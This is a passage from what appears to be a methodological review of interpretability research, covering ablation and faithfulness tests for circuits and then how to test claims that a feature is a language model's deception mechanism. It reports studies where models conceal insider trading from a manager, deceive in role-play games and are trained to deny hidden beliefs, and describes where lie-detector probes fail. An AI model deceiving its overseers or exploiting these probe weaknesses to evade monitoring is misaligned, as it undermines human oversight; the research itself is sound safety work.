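The result in the last row of the table depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and these average 137.5%. Percentages for single prompts also become extreme when the full model's logit difference is near zero. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. Miller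 and colleagues found outliers of this size, but percentages also varied widely among ordinary prompts, with the middle half covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit's good average therefore comes partly from prompts where it recovers more than 100% offsetting prompts where it recovers less.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue, for example, that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections. But no replacement value is right in general, because the choice of value changes what the circuit has to do. They show this with a tiny transformer whose true mechanism is known, because a program called Tracr compiled it from a few lines of code. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only position information,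 which is the same on every prompt. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection to pass the test. It does need the connection if the replacement value is zero, because the model then loses the position information and fails.

This had caused confusion in earlier work, which compared three automatic search methods with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three seemed to make mistakes, but they replaced activations with those from other prompts, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the circuit that this replacement requires, and had all three ablate connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

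The same choice also affects what a score of zero means. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model left about a third of the answers correct, as guessing would. Replacing every activation with one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport left none correct, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer.

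### When the replacement decides the verdict

The replacement value can determine whether a circuit seems to work. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A typical prompt lists twelve sentences of two kinds, such as compliments and complaints, each followed by an arbitrary label, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

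In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, researchers identified 67 attention heads with specific roles, such as finding earlier sentences of the same kind and copying their labels. They kept these heads and replaced the output of the other thousand or so at the last position. They later added 12 heads, then another 110, and repeated the test with a different replacement. The table gives the margin for two kinds of label.

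| Replacement for the other heads | Heads kept | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Average over ordinary text | 67 named heads | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Average over ordinary text | 67 random heads | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Average over ordinary text | None | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
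| Activation from a matched prompt | About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Activation from a matched prompt | None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads. The comparison with random heads shows that the test itself had stopped working. Without that comparison, a researcher who ran only this test would have concluded that the circuit was wrong. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts, and Gao and Gao think that replacing a thousand heads with them put the last layers into a state they had never been in.

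With activations from matched prompts, 79 named heads kept 49% of the margin for one kind of label and 59% for the other, well above the random heads. The results still depended on how the prompts were matched. In an early version of the experiment, the matched prompt differed only in its pair of labels, so it contained the same sentence to classify. The 79 heads scored 0.49 above the intact model on labels like "foo" in that version, but 0.28 below it in the corrected one.

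Gao and Gao call the set of 189 heads complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because it does better than the intact model. By Wang and colleagues' standard, it is less faithful than the smaller set of 79 heads, because its gap from the intact model on labels like "foo" is 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller set. The larger set leaves out heads that the model normally uses to suppress the answer. All of these tests let the model process the twelve examples normally, so they cover only how it reads out the answer at the end.

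### Scoring a circuit on other prompts

Researchers usually test a circuit on prompts like those they used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits on different versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the grammar (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept 200 others for testing.

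Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$, and $f(C_i, D_j)$ its normalised faithfulness on the test prompts of variant $j$. The loss from using the wrong variant's circuit is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

They counted a transfer as failed if this loss was larger than the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

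| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In an entity-binding prompt, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. Rai and colleagues found a circuit using questions about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Testing only questions about the first object would have made it look like an excellent circuit for entity binding.

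The totals need careful interpretation because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, and any loss above the noise threshold counts as a failure, even a small one. A one-way transfer may mean only that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence that a model handles two versions of one task differently.

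High faithfulness on a mixture of prompts doesn't show that the model handles them all the same way. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

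The combined circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. The score did not show that the search had put two mechanisms into one circuit.

### When two circuits are the same account

Two different circuits found in a model may reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D", and varied only how common the tokens were. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appears in the training data, and added a control that drew tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran the circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

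The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the words determine which one.

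To check that their tests could find a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both the circuits and their performance. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the matching band, but could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also didn't look for differences at particular positions in the text or between features inside a component.

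Both studies support comparing circuits by running each one on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues' data show how little can be learned from listing the connections two circuits share. They measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions. Some of the failed transfers may come from an unlucky search, because Rai and colleagues' noise threshold doesn't account for the variation between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues found.

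Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the choice between components and connections also affects measured accuracy here. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any of them belongs to the circuit. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected, and hid differences between circuits. In the name circuit, keeping only the specified connections had raised the score instead, so researchers can't correct for this choice by assuming it always has the same effect.

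### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, which combine inputs of 0 or 1, so that they could check every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one passed. Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation of what its parts did. Searching the network for a given algorithm didn't help, because several algorithms matched the same network and one algorithm matched several parts of it.

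The six-component XOR network from Hadad and colleagues' work has 64 possible circuits, and 16 of them give the right output on every input. One is $v_1$ alone, which passes on $x_2$. Another is $v_2$ with $v_4$, which computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$ and gets the same result by cancelling $x_1$. These are different accounts of how the network works, but all 16 circuits pass Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, because removing a component from an XOR changes the outputs of the circuit and the full network in the same way. If we also require that no group of components can be dropped, five circuits remain: $v_1$, and four pairs like $v_2$ and $v_4$.

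Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation, since an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it might be enough. This seems reasonable for predicting behaviour on familiar inputs, but riskier for stopping a behaviour by disabling one circuit.

In Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues' *ApproxBrain* (2026), sufficiency is a property of a whole family of subsets. The authors work with simulations of a fruit fly's nervous system, built from maps of its neurons and their connections. For a set of neurons $S$, let $D(S)$ be the average loss in performance when only $S$ remains, and $p_{\text{fail}}(S)$ the share of simulations in which the behaviour fails. The sufficient sets are

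$$\mathcal{F}_{\epsilon,\rho} = \{S : D(S) \le \epsilon,\; p_{\text{fail}}(S) \le \rho\}$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ are the largest loss and the largest failure rate that the researchers will accept. A claim that a circuit is sufficient is incomplete without the task and these two numbers.

Mahdavi and colleagues' main example is a published circuit of 148 neurons for walking. Its loss averaged only 0.017 over 32 simulations with new parameters, and it never failed. Most of its neurons carry the input or drive the muscles, and the search isn't allowed to remove those. Three are interneurons, which connect other neurons, and removing any one of them stopped the circuit from working. Removing one interneuron raised the loss to 0.912, and putting a different neuron in its place brought the loss back down to 0.078. The altered circuit is therefore sufficient if the highest accepted loss is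 0.10, but not if it is 0.05. With the 0.05 limit, the published circuit was the only one of its size that they could certify.

Changing the task also changed which neurons were in the solution. The best solutions found for two tasks had 155 and 149 neurons. Leaving aside the input and output neurons, the two solutions used 11 neurons between them and shared only 3. These results come from a simulation, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. But the same definition applies to a circuit in a language model, where researchers also choose a task and a tolerance.

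### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the scores of random circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They tested whether the proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5% significance level, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

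They applied the test to four circuits from the literature. Two GPT-2 small circuits, one for the name task and one for completing a date with a later year, beat random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's connections. Two circuits from tiny transformers, one for induction and one for predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, beat random circuits that contained 30% of the connections.

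A circuit can beat much larger random circuits while leaving out a lot of what the model uses. If a behaviour needs 50 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each connection with a probability of 90% will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Beating such circuits shows only that the researchers' selection was much better than chance.

The same paper has a matching test of necessity, which checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model, but the Python circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. In GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues also found that ablating either circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from matched prompts, but not with zero ablation. This matches the finding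 by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues for the name circuit, where the damage also depended on how the remaining heads processed the replacements.

### Stricter tests

Shi and colleagues also wrote three tests that only an ideal circuit should pass:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed any share between 40% and 60%.
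- *Independence*: once the circuit is ablated, the model's remaining performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to its normal performance on that prompt.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They included two Tracr models as a check, since the true circuits are known.

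| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Always equal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name task | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python variable names | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the Python circuit passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in the main text but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections were significant. The later-year and name circuits failed the test. The researchers removed about half of the later-year circuit's connections and about 20% of the name circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

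These verdicts are less decisive than they look in a table of passes and fails. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the other half passes.

In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the data don't show a problem, so a small or noisy dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass this way. With enough data, even a trivial dependence makes a circuit fail the independence test. The later-year circuit failed that test with a measured dependence that rounds to 0.000, while the induction circuit passed with 0.001. The two tasks use different scores, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable, but they show that passing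 or failing isn't a reliable guide to how large the dependence is.

The tests also don't evaluate the choice of ablation method. They can show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance under one method, but another method could still reverse it.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

A random circuit controls for how many parts the researchers remove. It doesn't control for how far each removal moves the residual stream. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a baseline for this. Mean ablation adds the difference $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to a component's output $x$, where $\bar{x}$ is its average output. Their baseline adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If the output is (3, 1) and the average is (1, 1), mean ablation adds (−2, 0) and the baseline might add (0, −2). The change has the same size and enters at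 the same place, but it no longer removes what the component computed. The difference in accuracy between the two runs is the content effect:

$$C = \text{accuracy after the shuffled change} - \text{accuracy after the real ablation}$$

They tested image classifiers on 50,000 pictures. In DeiT-Small, which relies on attention throughout, the real ablation of a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the content effect averaged over layers was close to zero (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016 points). Ranking that model's layers by ablation damage would mostly have ranked them by how sensitive the network is to any disturbance there.

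The layers may still contain something useful. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so any content effect would be small. Relative to the damage, the MambaVision models' content effects on accuracy were similar to those of Swin-T, another attention-based classifier. Across the MambaVision models, removing all layers of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, and far more than shuffled changes to the same layers. The baseline can therefore give a null result for single components that matter a great deal as a group. The two changes can also lower the score equally for different reasons, since one can remove information while the other adds noise. Kousar and Zia tested only image models, so it is unknown how much of the damage in language models would remain after this comparison.

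### Causal scrubbing

The methods above test which parts belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what each part does. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the method replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the researchers' hypothesis is right. It works as follows:

1. State which components matter and which property of the prompt each one tracks.
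2. Separate the model into all its paths from input to output, so that a component that feeds two later ones can receive a different replacement on each path.
3. Replace each activation in the circuit with one from another prompt that has the same value of the property. Replace activations outside the circuit with ones from random prompts.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and check whether the model performs as well as before.

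Suppose a model classifies the sum of two digits as even or odd. The hypothesis is that component A tracks whether the first digit is even, component B tracks whether the second is, and nothing else matters. To test this on the digits 4 and 7, researchers could take A's activation from a run on 8 and 3, and B's from a run on 2 and 5. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "odd". If A also encoded the size of the first digit and later layers used it, such swaps would sometimes change the output, performance would fall, and the researchers could reject the hypothesis. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss the error, because A would run on its original input and supply both the digit's parity and its size.

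Causal scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis for being too specific. If the researchers claim that A tracks the exact digit, they may replace its activation only with activations from other prompts that start with 4. Such replacements also preserve whether the digit is even, so the hypothesis passes even though the model uses much less information than the hypothesis claims. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every component depends on the entire prompt allows no replacements, so it always passes. A pass is therefore more informative when the hypothesis allows replacements from very different prompts.

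Like a faithfulness test, the method can also miss a second route if the scrambled activity there doesn't interfere. If the researchers look only at average performance, replacements that help on some prompts can offset replacements that hurt performance on others, as in the name circuit's faithfulness score.

Computation is another limit, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 26 options. Over 12 layers, that makes $26^{12}$ paths, or about 95 quadrillion. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments, noting that it is often impractical. Later methods dropped the claims about what each component tracks and tested only whether a path matters.

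## Which test does a claim about deception need?

Suppose researchers report that "feature F is the model's deception mechanism". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. On that definition, the researchers' sentence combines at least four claims, and each needs its own test.

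| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| F can be read when the model deceives | Train a probe, or compare F's activation on deceptive and honest answers | F's activation is the same on both |
| Deception fails without F | Ablate F, or replace its activation with one from a matched honest run | The model still deceives |
| F brings deception about | Copy F's activation from a deceptive run into a matched honest run, or steer along F | The model stays honest |
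| F and nothing else does so | Both kinds of intervention, plus a search for alternatives | The model deceives while F is silent, or another component also produces deception |

The claim that nothing else produces deception is the hardest to support, because researchers can't try every alternative. But they can look for prompts on which the model still deceives after they ablate F, or repeat the search with other random seeds. A search that finds nothing is more convincing if the same method has found a second mechanism that researchers deliberately built into a model.

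Few uses of F require all four claims.

### Treating F's silence as reassurance

A company might release a model's answer because F was inactive while the model wrote it. This is safe only if F is necessary for deception in every relevant case, so the argument fails if the model has even one way to deceive without F. F doesn't have to be sufficient for deception, and it could be active during many honest answers without making its inactivity weaker evidence of honesty.

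A probe can refute this kind of necessity but can't establish it. If F is inactive during some deceptive answers, those answers didn't need its activity. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for factual statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They applied it to ten sets of honest and deceptive answers and measured the probability that it scored a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The result was 0.984 on a set where the prompts told the model to lie. It was 0.374 on a set where the prompts pressured the model to deny facts it knew, so deceptive answers there tended to score lower than honest ones.

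Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but the score on the hardest set was only 0.697. Probes trained on part of the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers, but none of the more general probes detected the difference in every set.

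A backup that takes over only when researchers ablate F is less of a problem for this use, because F is still active in ordinary runs. But the same backup might take over on prompts where F is inactive even without ablation, so researchers who find such a backup should look for those prompts.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several auditing tools, which can be useful even if it only tracks something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Relying only on the absence of a signal from F requires something close to the strong hope to hold, and they consider that hope well out of reach for current methods.

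### Treating F's activity as an accusation

F's activity justifies accusing a model of deception only if F at its natural strength is sufficient for deception. F must also be inactive during fiction, role play and honest mistakes. It doesn't matter for this use whether the model can also deceive without F, because a lie told while F is inactive doesn't make an accusation false.

This condition is hard to meet if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and that F is active on 95 of them and on 99 (1%) of the 9,900 honest answers. About half of the accusations based on F would then be wrong.

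Natarajan and colleagues found that their original probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software problems in the Boeing 737 MAX, given after a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. They suggest the probe may respond to honesty when the role calls for a lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on role play. They gave three models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected false answers from 15 characters, with about 100 questions for each. They also collected the models' true answers to the same questions as ordinary assistants. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes ranked a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one with a probability between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false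 answers followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328.

The researchers also tested whether the probes were detecting obedience to instructions rather than truth. In one example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on such questions, and the exception had its scores reversed on other tests. Anyone using these probes would have tended to accuse the model of deception when it gave a correct answer that broke an instruction.

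A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the true answer violates an instruction, scored 0.976 with both answers after the character's prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket questions, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. They expect other confusions to remain.

Whether F should be active during role play depends on what the model is accused of. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claims as lies, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Their probe would therefore flag the model for playing a flat-earther at the user's request. This is useful for catching falsehoods, but it is poor evidence that the model is trying to deceive that user. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such role play counts as strategic deception.

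### Removing deception by suppressing F

If a developer wants to prevent deception by suppressing F, F must be necessary for deception, and the model must keep its other abilities when F is suppressed. Backups matter more for this use than for monitoring, because suppressing F may itself cause them to take over. The developer therefore has to measure deception while F is suppressed, on prompts like those the model will receive in use.

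F doesn't have to be sufficient for suppressing it to work. It could be a permissive cause, like fuel in a car. F may also support harmless abilities, so the developer should check tasks that resemble deception, such as writing fiction, bluffing in a card game, or explaining what another person wrongly believes.

Suppressing F also makes it useless as a monitor, because it then stays inactive whatever the model does. A developer who suppresses F needs another indicator to monitor for deception.

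### From an intervention to ordinary runs

A monitor reads F without changing it, so researchers need a reason to apply the results of an intervention to ordinary runs. Let $y$ mean that an answer is deceptive, and $y_{F=v}$ that it would be deceptive if researchers set F to the value $v$. On prompts where F already has the value $v$, setting it to $v$ changes nothing, so

$$P(y \mid F = v) = P(y_{F=v} \mid F = v)$$

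The left side is how often an answer is deceptive when F has the value $v$, which is what a monitor's user wants to know. The right side describes an intervention on the same prompts. Researchers usually estimate it by setting F to $v$ on other prompts, where F would normally have a different value. This estimate applies to the original prompts if both groups respond to that value in the same way.

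Suppose F averages 1 on honest answers and 4 on deceptive ones, and never exceeds 6. Raising F from 1 to 4 makes the model deceive on 60% of prompts that it would normally answer honestly. If a monitor then finds a value of 4 on a similar prompt, that is some evidence that F is contributing to deception. Suppose instead that steering F to 30 makes the model deceive on 95% of prompts. F never reaches 30 in ordinary runs, so this result doesn't carry over to them. The effect may begin only above 10, through a dormant pathway like those Makelov and colleagues described.

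A monitor can also work on familiar prompts when F has no effect on the answer, as long as something else in the model causes both F and the answer. Interventions are useful because this correlation may not hold on new prompts. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments, the earlier probes worked when truth and obedience coincided and failed when the researchers separated them.

### What to count as deception

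An intervention can damage a model, so researchers should count a false statement as deception only if it is coherent and the model has the knowledge to avoid it. To check for this knowledge, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded those that the model didn't answer correctly.

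Researchers should repeat this check while steering along F. If the model then also answers neutral questions wrongly, it may have lost access to the facts, in which case its false answers are errors rather than deception.

A model's correct answer under a neutral prompt doesn't prove that it held the right belief when it gave a false answer under a different prompt. Smith and colleagues found prompts that seem to change what a model believes, which would make its false answer sincere. To get stronger evidence, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to express a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One version reasoned that the user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

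Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the original models to lie. This measure averages accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the trained lies, the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, while a language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach involves a circularity, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

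A model may make a false statement by reflex even when it knows the correct answer. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can distinguish reflex from deliberate deception by changing what the recipient knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

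### Four misattributions

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four ways to infer too much from a deceptive answer and tests each on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier hidden choice. Shkolnikov showed the models ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and inserted the reply "DONE" himself. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model's state was too, and it couldn't contain a choice specific to one run. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. Luo and colleagues had interpreted changing answers in a similar game as drift in a model's beliefs. When Shkolnikov stated a secret choice in the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared.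 So F being active when a model gives a false account of an earlier choice doesn't show that the model made a choice and is hiding it.

*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that the model preferred the answer it gave. Models often pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model can give a false answer even when the true one has a higher score. Shkolnikov asked the models to count entries in a 20-line equipment log and recorded the scores of "Yes" and "No" before the models chose either. Under the sampling rule, the false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model preferred the true answer. Researchers who test F should therefore measure the logit difference as well as count lies. The count still matters to users because they receive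 the sampled answer.

*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model prefers a false answer because it gains something by misleading the recipient. Shkolnikov adapted a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues in which a trading system called Alpha buys shares after an insider tip. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. He measured the preference for concealment as

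$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

where $D$ is the deceptive answer and $T$ the truthful one. With nothing to gain or lose, this preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the prompt said that Amy didn't know the source of the trade than when it said she did. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones.

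This is evidence that the recipient's knowledge affects the model's preference, which we wouldn't expect if the preference were a pure reflex. But the sentence that says Amy knows also repeats the fact that Alpha has to admit, and that repetition alone might make the truthful answer more likely. A follow-up experiment didn't settle whether the models were responding to what Amy might come to believe. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit the profits, but the models often answered questions about this rule incorrectly. The experiments therefore don't show whether financial gain influenced the answers.

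*Emergence misattribution* is mistakenly assuming that a model developed a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov compared two prompts. Both gave Alpha a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, and the second also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first and he cut off the reasoning before it revealed an answer, the differences were about 36 and 29 points. The experiment, which he had not preregistered, shows that a goal alone had less effect than a goal with a ready-made strategy, but not that the models can't devise such a strategy.

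Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective originating in a model itself. It is unclear what evidence could show this, since training shapes everything a model does. Developers can suppress or monitor F without settling this question, but a feature they tested on scripted lies may not be active when the model has to work out for itself how to deceive.

### Stating the claim

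Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for claims in interpretability. Among other things, researchers should state what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, and where the claim stops applying. For an intervention, most of this fits into one sentence:

*Intervention* on *component*, with *replacement value or strength*, changed *measure* from *baseline* to *result* on *prompts*, while *controls* changed it to *result*.

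With invented numbers, "feature F is the model's deception mechanism" might become:

In model M, ablating F in layer 20 (replacing its activation with its average over honest answers) lowered the share of lies from 62% to 14% on 500 new customer questions in sales conversations. A lie is a coherent false answer to a question that M answers correctly under a neutral prompt, both with and without the ablation. Equally large changes along 100 random directions left the share of lies between 57% and 64%. The ablation lowered M's accuracy on unrelated questions by 1 percentage point. On 300 similar prompts that M usually answers honestly, raising F to its average over lies increased the share of lies from 3% to 21%. On 200 prompts that ask M to report errors in its own code, the ablation left the share of lies at 40%. The tests did not include fiction or role play.

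A developer could reasonably use these results to justify suppressing F in sales conversations, after checking how this affects a wider range of abilities. The results don't show that M is honest when F is inactive, because M still lies about its code without F. They also don't show that M is lying whenever F is active, because F at its natural strength rarely produced a lie and nobody has checked whether it is also active in fiction.

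## What have interventions on deception shown so far?

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can go back and forth between honesty and deception for many sentences before settling on either. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) located the sentence at which four such models settled on deceiving, then tested whether a small set of attention heads supported that sentence.

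### Locating the decision

The models, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters, played roles in five situations where deception could benefit them. A card player can lie about which cards are on the table. A guide earns more if someone takes longer to walk through a maze. A financial adviser gets the highest commission for the worst product, a car seller knows about hidden defects, and a job candidate can invent a better offer from another company. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's wording. The maze rule is crude because it counts every move off the shortest path as deceptive, including honest mistakes.

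The prompts don't include an instruction to deceive, but they give the model a goal that deception serves, and some also name the deceptive option. The car seller, for example, has to choose between actions called DISCLOSE_ISSUE and CONCEAL_ISSUE. Treating the results as evidence that models devise deceptive strategies on their own would be what Shkolnikov calls emergence misattribution.

To find the decision, Merrill and Srivastava cut a piece of reasoning off after sentence $k$, let the model finish it 50 times, and calculated the share of endings that were deceptive, $\hat p(k)$. They then measured how much each sentence changed that share:

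$$\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$$

If 10 of 50 endings are deceptive when the model continues from sentence 20, and 35 of 50 are when it continues from sentence 21, sentence 21 raises the share of deceptive endings from 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers counted any rise above 0.3 as a commitment to deceive, because a rise that large would rarely happen by chance with 50 endings.

In one card game, the share jumped when the model stopped weighing tactics and began a sentence with "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". Human readers noticed such changes too. A majority of them predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence.

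Many lies had no such turning point. The share of deceptive reasoning traces with a commitment sentence ranged from 16% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 58% in the smallest Qwen model. The patching experiments cover only these traces, so they don't test deception that builds up gradually or is likely from the start.

### Patching the commitment sentence

Each patching experiment compares two continuations of the same reasoning:

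1. Take the deceptive sentence that the model wrote at the turning point, and an honest continuation that it wrote from the same preceding text.
2. Run the model on the honest version and save the activations of the chosen heads at each token.
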